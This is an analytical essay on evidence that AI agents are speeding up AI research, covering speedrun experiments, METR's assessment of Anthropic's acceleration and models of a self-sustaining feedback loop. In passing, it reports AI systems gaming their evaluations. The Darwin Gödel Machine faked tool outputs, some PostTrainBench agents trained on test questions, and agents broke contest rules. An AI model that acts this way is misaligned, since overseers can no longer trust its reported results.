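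A list of records leaves out the failed attempts and their cost. In July, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun itself and tracked the spending. It summarised the results with a new measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on a small budget because they find the easy improvements cheaply, but they fall behind on a large one because they run out of improvements they can find.

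To calculate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a Claude model estimate the effort behind each record. Each 1% improvement took an estimated 16 hours or so, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record, with 32 GPUs each and up to $10,000 to spend over five days.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the code again, so their horizon is zero. The two newest models made real gains. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, which gave it a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made training about 4% faster.

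A company can't keep making progress just by running an agent again and again, even if the agent beats a person on the first $2,000. METR explains why with what it calls the apple-picking model. An agent can reach only the lower apples on the tree, and it picks most of those on its first run. That leaves little for a second run, while people can still pick the higher apples.

The dollar figures are rough. The price of human work leaves out most of the time contributors spent reading and thinking, which one of them estimated at around 500 hours over the year. METR therefore also calculated the horizons for a lower and a higher price.

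| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the first two rows, the price of labour rises by a factor of 2.5 and the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than 27. The horizon rises so much more because the agents improve quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so a small change in the human line moves the crossing point a long way. I would therefore put more weight on the size of the improvement, which is small, at 1.5%, and does not depend on the price of labour.

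Agents spent their budgets very differently from people. Experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to the GPUs. METR thinks a more economical setup would lower the cost but probably not raise the best speed the agents reached. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

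METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes the project would accept. METR estimates that the acceptable changes produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected one change from each model as brittle because both were fitted too closely to the exact target score. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and liked best a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own training runs.

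With more computing power and some supervision, agents have beaten a human record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, for two weeks on another version of the contest. In this version, entrants may change little except the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch) and its settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, Claude Code reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990, and Codex reached 2,950.

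The agents had a lot of help. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the rules. Both agents could also read what human contestants were publishing, and those contestants had overtaken them before the final session. In one session, the company accepted only ideas that did not recombine existing ones, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

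In these tests, the gain gets smaller as the starting code gets better. The gain was 52-fold on code with a lot of room for improvement, 11% on code that Karpathy had been tuning for weeks, and 1% to 2% in contests where many people had already competed. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and the models differed. Frontier companies probably have code at every level of optimization. The code for their largest training runs is likely to resemble the speedrun's, while a script that someone wrote last week for a new experiment may have as much room for improvement as the code in Anthropic's test. If so, agents could save researchers a lot of waiting without making the final training run much cheaper.

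### Scaffolding and training methods

An agent's performance also depends on its scaffolding, the code around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and handles errors. Scaffolding is convenient to improve because testing a change doesn't require training a new model.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are very hard to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, replaces the proof with a test. It rewrites its own code, tries the new version on a coding benchmark and keeps an archive of past versions, so that it can return to an older one and develop it in another direction. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*,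 a survey of the field on a personal blog, the system raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. It also faked some tool outputs, and its developers had humans do the final checking.

This system is closer to Yudkowsky's "seed AI" than anything in the previous section, since it modifies itself. But it rewrites only its scaffolding, so the gain comes from using the same underlying model better. The rise from 20% to 50% also doesn't show that each rewrite made the next one easier to find, which a recursive loop would need.

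Improvements to scaffolding can carry over well from one model to another. The same survey describes LIFE-HARNESS, whose developers examined thousands of failed agent attempts. They found that poor reasoning was the least common cause of failure and that most failures came from faults such as badly formatted tool calls. They evolved the scaffolding around a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the improvements also helped seventeen other models. This makes sense if the faults lay in the interface, which all the models share.

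Another system, SIA, can change both the scaffolding and the model's parameters. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, it reached at most 50% by changing only the scaffolding, and 70% once it could also train the model. However, its developers measured the gain on the same tasks the system had practised on. The result shows that the gains from the two kinds of change can add up, but not that the model became better at anything else.

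Agents have had less success when they run the training themselves. The PostTrainBench benchmark gives an agent a pretrained model to post-train. On average, even the best agent fell far short of human developers' results, although agents did better than the developers on one subtask with a very clear score. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

The Meta-Agent Challenge, which gave AI systems a day to build a working agent from scratch, had similar results. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple baseline by a human engineer, and the same instructions could produce a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next. An unreliable system can still be useful if a good test identifies its successes, as in autoresearch, where about 97% of attempts failed. But making many attempts is more practical in autoresearch, where each takes five minutes on one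 GPU, than in the Meta-Agent Challenge, where each can take up to a day.

### Architectures, and whether small gains survive at scale

An autoresearch agent can in principle redesign the whole network, but in practice it mostly adjusts settings. In an online exchange with Karpathy, the pseudonymous forum user kraddypatties objected that the recent enthusiasm "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Karpathy called this short-sighted because the agent learns from earlier experiments and can change any code, but he conceded that without more specific instructions it seems to default to something like tuning.

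Karpathy later told an agent to look for inspiration in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent did more tuning and also changed the architecture. Some of the architectural changes helped, and the training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This shows that an agent can implement architectural ideas and find out which ones help. It is weaker evidence that an agent can invent them, because Karpathy had pointed it to a project full of ideas that people had already tested.

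The speedrun's early records mostly applied techniques from published research. METR singles out two architectural ideas from the later stages as new. One is a form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other), and the other is a way of feeding information about pairs of tokens into every layer. Both came from human contributors. In METR's July analysis, an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up as a copied one, although this figure relies on a model's estimates of how long people had worked.

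A new architecture has to work in large models, and small experiments don't always show whether it will. When Karpathy tuned nanochat's batch size on a 12-layer model, about half a million tokens worked best, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. An agent that tested only the small model would have kept the smaller batch size because it scored well there, and that setting would have been wrong for the larger model.

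METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. An agent that tests ideas on small models is likely to miss such innovations, because their advantage may be too small to notice in a five-minute run. The agent then discards them and keeps tricks that help only small models.

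Some discoveries made on small models also work on larger ones. A contributor to the speedrun invented an optimizer called Muon, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Karpathy's 20 changes also worked in a model with twice as many layers, though both of his models were tiny by commercial standards. Kahn reports that Karpathy's plan for frontier companies is to have swarms of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Karpathy says the rest is "just engineering". But tests get more expensive as models get larger, and METR points out that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it knows how a pretraining method performs in a frontier model. Trying 700 ideas to find 20 would be too expensive at that scale.

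### Open-ended research

In the experiments so far, a person had already reduced the problem to a score for the AI to improve. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project that gave Claude agents more freedom to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses, sharing their findings with each other, and trying again.

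The project measured success as the share of a gap that a method closes:

(score with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that scored 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000.

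The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, so comparing results alone overstates how well the agents did. The two efforts were closer in cost. If the researchers worked a total of 80 hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour, their time cost $12,000, not counting any computing they used. On that estimate, the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for perhaps one and a half times the cost, which is still impressive.

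The larger problem is that, according to Anthropic, the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". One likely explanation is that the agents could test their ideas repeatedly on the same setup, and so found methods that suited it particularly well. A method that closes 97% of the gap only in the laboratory may be less useful to a company supervising its real models than one that closes less of the gap but works everywhere. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

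### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. In Anthropic's next-step test, described earlier, Mythos Preview did better than the researcher in 64% of the cases where the researcher had gone astray. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

The choice of cases pushes the first figure up, because the original decisions were selected because they had bad outcomes and the model's suggestions were not. Many sensible alternatives look better than a decision that is known to have turned out badly, and some of those decisions may have been reasonable but unlucky.

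Neither figure is therefore the model's success rate in ordinary research. That rate depends on how often researchers go astray. If they do so at a share *e* of all decisions, the model's suggestion is better at a rate of roughly

0.64 × *e* + 0.20 × (1 − *e*)

If one decision in ten is a mistake, the model does better than the researcher about 24% of the time. It would do better on more than half of all decisions only if researchers made mistakes on more than about two-thirds of them. This is a simplification, because the two sets of moments are extremes and many real decisions fall in between. But it shows why a model can score 64% on this test and still have worse judgement than the people it works with. The model could be a valuable adviser if something else, such as a stalled experiment, signalled that the researcher was probably on the wrong track.

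In Prime Intellect's logs, the agents showed poor taste over days of work. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), so some good ideas may have failed because the settings were wrong. In the first session they gave up on a family of optimizers that includes SOAP, but by the last session both agents' best entries used a version of SOAP. The agents also kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code prune its final entry thoroughly and readjust some settings, the step count improved by about 20, a third of the margin by which the entry beat the human record.

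These lapses also make it harder to tell why the session that allowed only new ideas failed. The ideas may have been bad, or the agents may have tested good ideas poorly. If the testing was the problem, clearer instructions might fix much of it, because it is easy to write a rule that agents must retune the learning rate before giving up on an optimizer.

Anthropic argues that taste may matter less than people assume, because great ideas such as the transformer come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude already does this kind of work well. The speedrun partly supports this argument. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate contributions made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ones sped it up by a further factor of only about 1.5.

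But many of those shallow contributions applied techniques that researchers elsewhere had worked hard to invent. A speedrun contributor gained 30% with little effort by adopting FlexAttention, a tool for writing attention code, but someone had to create FlexAttention first. Agents that are good at applying ideas will speed up progress while there are ideas to apply, and for now many of those ideas come from people.

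Research taste may still improve with the next models, as other skills have. Karpathy thinks that researchers at the big companies trust their own intuition too much. But according to The Decoder, he also thinks that the gains in coding and other easily checked work will not carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure. Training by trial and error needs a score for each attempt, and it may take months to score a choice of research direction.

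## Is AI progress speeding up because of AI?

AI agents that cannot yet do research alone could still help people improve models faster. If they are helping, a company's models should gain more capability in a year than they used to. But faster gains could also come from more chips, more staff or a good idea, so the evidence has to show both that progress has sped up and that AI is the reason.

Progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI labour. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came at about the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. At the time, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code, so AI labour is very unlikely to have been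 the cause. A 90% increase is a factor of 1.9, the same factor METR measured at Anthropic two years later, so an acceleration of that size is not in itself evidence of a feedback loop.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of the evidence about the recent acceleration comes from an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to the German translation of their summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably to cause one.

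thezvi reproduces METR's list of the data it saw. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute by domain, headcount, spending on agents, and documents about research that AI had contributed autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration collected data and did some of the analysis. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews left out certain topics.

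METR therefore depended on the company for its data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and free usage.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect this ratio, which compares rates of increase rather than scores. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year matched its progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

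The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Their scores keep rising at the faster rate, which makes it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that.

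METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version gave a factor of about two, according to Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only how far the scores scatter around the fitted line, not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing or whether the earlier period is a fair baseline. Most of METR's team, but not all, agreed on the factor of two.

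### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Computing power is an alternative explanation for the faster progress, but only if it began to grow faster too. Anthropic trains its models with more of it every year, and larger training runs usually produce better models, but that was also true before October 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training compute grows fourfold every year and that each fourfold increase adds seven points to the index. Compute then adds seven points every year. To explain why one year brings more progress than the last, it would have to start growing more than fourfold a year.

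METR, which had Anthropic's training compute figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But agents need inference compute, so part of what counts as AI's contribution also depends on Anthropic buying or renting more chips.

Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring more people, finding better data or making a research breakthrough. Rodriguez says that any of these might have started the acceleration, but that none could explain why it has lasted so long. A breakthrough typically raises the scores once, so they keep rising at the faster rate only if another follows.

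People seem to have started the speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability at Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who had worked with older, weaker models. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

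METR estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though Infobae notes that METR considers that number very uncertain. If both accounts are right, AI replaced human breakthroughs as the main cause within about a year. This is possible, since Claude became much more useful over those months. But the 80% then depends on how each cause changed over time, which is hard to work out even with internal data.

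Some of the evidence for the estimate is public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their own areas, and one described finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The researchers also reported early signs of autonomous research in several parts of the training process.

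The timing is only weak evidence, since much else at Anthropic was growing quickly in the same period. The remark about ten ideas is more useful because it describes a mechanism. If most ideas fail, a team that can test ten in the time it once took to test one will find good ones sooner, even if Claude has no better judgement than the researchers. But one remark doesn't show how much of the company's progress came from this.

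The 80% refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 1, or 0.8, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. On this reading, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) as it would otherwise be.

Another reading is that the causes multiply, so AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. The two readings give nearly the same answer unless the total is large. The table applies the 80% share to METR's central estimate and to both ends of its range.

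| Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI, if the causes add | Speed-up due to AI, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.41 |

Both readings assume that Anthropic would have kept up its old pace without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, its pace would have dropped, and AI's effect is larger than the table shows. The share could also differ from row to row. If the total speed-up is only 1.3, a single human breakthrough could explain more than a fifth of it.

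A factor of 1.7 is also useful context for the staff's reports of their own productivity. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Todd estimates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other inputs, especially compute.

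If the same relationship holds for larger gains, researchers would have to be about four times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. (1.6^0.39 is about 1.2, and 4^0.39 is about 1.7.) That is far less than the factor of 12 that staff reported in October, but more than most outside researchers had thought likely.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. Its redactions include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

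Readers can therefore see the argument that scores have risen faster since October 2025, but they cannot check how METR divided the acceleration between AI and other causes. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled how much of it came from AI. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

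Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This reason is credible, because competitors would want a precise account of what speeds up AI research. But it also means the public is less likely to see the evidence that best explains the acceleration.

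### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic made several estimates of its own before METR published its assessment. METR thought Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. According to Todd, when Anthropic published the fourfold productivity estimate for Mythos Preview in April, it calculated that even a true fourfold gain would make overall progress less than twice as fast.

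Opus 4.7, the next model after Mythos Preview, showed little sign of an acceleration. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above that line, well within the usual variation.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

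METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic had publicly described it as "less than two", which was accurate for the central estimate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had set one of its safety thresholds at a doubling, and the measurement is not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. Anthropic therefore presented a close call to the public as clearly below the threshold.

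KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

The system cards that followed gave lower figures than the private August estimate. The September card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure of 1.9 is higher because it included scores from new models that Anthropic had not released. So the higher figure doesn't show that research sped up further in the weeks between the two publications.

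### Was it one large training run?

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the benchmark scores differently. As Rodriguez summarises it, Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

The numbers fit reasonably well. Over a year, progress at 1.9 times the old rate instead of 1.4 adds half a year's progress at the old rate. Todd estimated in the spring that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, which put it four months ahead of the trend. He also noted that it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. The cheaper Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend, as one would expect if size was the main reason for the jump.

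METR's finding on training compute only partly addresses this objection. A company's compute can grow at the same average rate for years while individual training runs grow in steps. For example, two models of similar size might be followed by one five times larger. A period that begins just before a large step will show unusually fast progress, even if the long-run growth rate of compute hasn't changed.

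The later models are a better test. After a one-off jump, new models should stay a fixed distance above the old trend, while under a lasting acceleration the distance should keep growing. METR's estimate went up when it included the three unreleased models, which supports a lasting acceleration. This evidence would be weaker if each model was much larger than the one before, but METR saw the compute figures and is confident that size doesn't explain the increase.

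Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, instead points out that the benchmark trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the one part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR also says that the redacted evidence made it take the factor of two more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it can't persuade readers who want to check the evidence themselves. For them, 1.4 remains a reasonable estimate, just below METR's confidence interval but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3.

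Even a speed-up of 1.4 times would exceed what some well-informed people had expected. Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

### Anthropic against its rivals

Another objection is that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. Rodriguez gives two explanations that METR considers possible: Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than theirs.

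A company that is catching up can use methods that others have already shown to work, so it may improve quickly without being any better at finding new methods. Its pace should drop once it catches up. But if rivals tuned their models to the tests more closely than Anthropic did, their scores exaggerate their progress, and the comparison makes Anthropic look slower than it is.

A chart by Ramez Naam shows how much the baseline matters. Mythos Preview was six months of progress in two for Anthropic, but it was on trend for the industry as a whole. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare the model with those from OpenAI and Google, and it scored about 161. Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. A commenter on Todd's article points out that the company and industry comparisons both rely on the same Anthropic data.

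Naam's chart is good evidence that Anthropic did not pull far ahead of its rivals with Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence that progress inside Anthropic did not speed up, because a company that starts behind the industry's leaders and catches up has to improve faster than they do. The chart also predates the three internal models.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to test METR's result against the comparison with rivals. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced. A sceptic's change of mind is some evidence for the result, but public data can't show whether AI caused the acceleration.

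### The rest of the industry

The industry as a whole shows little sign of a second acceleration after the one in 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, it found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. If every leading company had doubled its pace in late 2025 and released the results, the later figure should have been clearly higher.

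But companies' AI may be improving faster than their public models show. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration is visible only if you include the more powerful models that companies keep for internal use. This seems partly true of Anthropic. METR's assessment covered no other company, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Google have similar models that would change the industry's trend.

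Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more formally. Epoch took the history of four measures of capability and fitted several curves to each, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. It then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

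Epoch's table of leading models supports this explanation. The best score among models without reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, a rate of less than 10 points a year. The best score among all models rose 14 or 15 points a year. So most of the speedup in the public data comes from a new training method that people developed.

OpenAI's published results don't show whether AI is speeding up the company's progress. Its agents' success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, but without figures for earlier years, readers can't tell whether that was faster than before.

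Revenue has the advantage that developers can't raise it by training on the test questions. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026.

Most of this acceleration could come from adding together the revenue of two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose Anthropic starts with a tenth of the total and grows 10-fold a year, while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold. Total revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year. Anthropic now has about a quarter of the total, so total revenue grows 5.1-fold in the second year, although neither company has sped up. Anthropic's revenue did grow much faster than usual in the first quarter of 2026, at an annualised rate of 81-fold, but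 Todd doubts that there is enough computing power to sustain this.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

METR's factor of two applies to what it calls well-specified tasks. A benchmark needs answers that somebody can mark, so the AECI consists mainly of tasks such as coding problems with a test for success. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so AI is likely to improve fastest on them, and the index may exaggerate its improvement in other kinds of work. According to uncutnews.ch, METR lists this among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

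The index can also miss improvements. METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects. Rodriguez cites the assessment's example of mathematics, in which test scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once a model can answer nearly every question in a test, its score has little room to rise, even if the model gets much better at research.

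It is therefore uncertain whether models are also improving twice as fast at choosing which experiments to run or interpreting strange results. If they are not, AI could keep speeding up coding and testing at Anthropic while the company still relied on people for the ideas behind its models. In McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

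## When would the loop keep accelerating by itself?

The loop would keep accelerating by itself if each improvement in AI led to enough further improvement to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. Progress would then keep speeding up even with a fixed staff and fixed computing power. While Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, the company was also hiring people and adding chips, and an acceleration that depends on such growth would stop when the growth stopped.

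Cunningham and colleagues worked out the condition under which the loop would keep accelerating by itself and, in September 2026, tried to quantify it. They estimate that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration but was getting stronger. Changing a single disputed figure reverses this estimate.

### From researchers to a feedback loop

Their model begins with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

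gain in *A* per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, a field that has become four times as efficient makes yearly gains twice as large as before, but its percentage growth rate is half what it was.

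An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of new gains to existing efficiency is 1 − β. Progress accelerates by itself only if this elasticity is above 1, meaning that every discovery makes the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues report that it is well below 1 in traditional industries, and that estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms.

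The core feedback loop adds another route from today's efficiency to tomorrow's gains, through AI capability. The strength of this route is the product of the elasticities along it, so the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

direct effect of efficiency on new gains + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new gains) > 1

Suppose 1% more efficiency directly raises new gains by 0.4% and also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that each 1% of capability raises new gains by 0.5%. The added capability then contributes 0.8 × 0.5%, or 0.4%, which brings the total to 0.8%. If better agents doubled the effect of capability on new gains, the total would be 1.2%.

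With a total of 0.8, efficiency keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling and has halved by the time efficiency has risen 32-fold. With a total of exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. With 1.2, it doubles over the same 32-fold rise and keeps increasing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing case "fizzle", using names from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

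### Turning the condition into something measurable

These elasticities are hard to observe, so Cunningham and colleagues make a simplifying assumption. They combine human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, which takes the place of *L* in Jones's equation. In his notation, the condition is now

(1 − β) + λ × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

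Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains the return to research, λ/β, as the number of times efficiency doubles when the research input doubles. The return is 1 if efficiency doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

This return can be estimated without knowing λ or β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas. The return is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The growth rate of effort is the average of the growth rates of staff, experiments and AI agents, weighted by the company's spending on each.

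### The calibration

To measure efficiency growth, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to pretrain a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. Research effort also seems to have roughly tripled each year. Headcount at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The return to research is therefore about 1.

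They estimate how capability responds to efficiency from the relationship between training compute and scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so each extra point is the same proportional gain, and get an elasticity of about 6.5. This means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

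There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, which is how much research effort rises with capability. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to keep accelerating by itself. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a company that switched its researchers from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would need to get about 15% more research done.

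They compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity had since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, the gain would be about 9% per point (1.09^16 is about 4), and the product of the three terms would be about 0.6, well short of 1. Productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

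The true return was probably below 9% per point. The fourfold estimate was self-reported and referred to Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was the more capable of the two, the gain has to be spread over more than 16 points. People's work is also only one part of research effort. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work has that weight, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6 (4^(1/3)), or 3% per point.

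METR's survey of technical workers also suggests a lower figure. The gain they reported in the value of their work rose from 1.3 times to 2 times in a year, while the best ECI score rose by about 14 or 15 points. That again gives about 3% per point, even before allowing for the other inputs to research.

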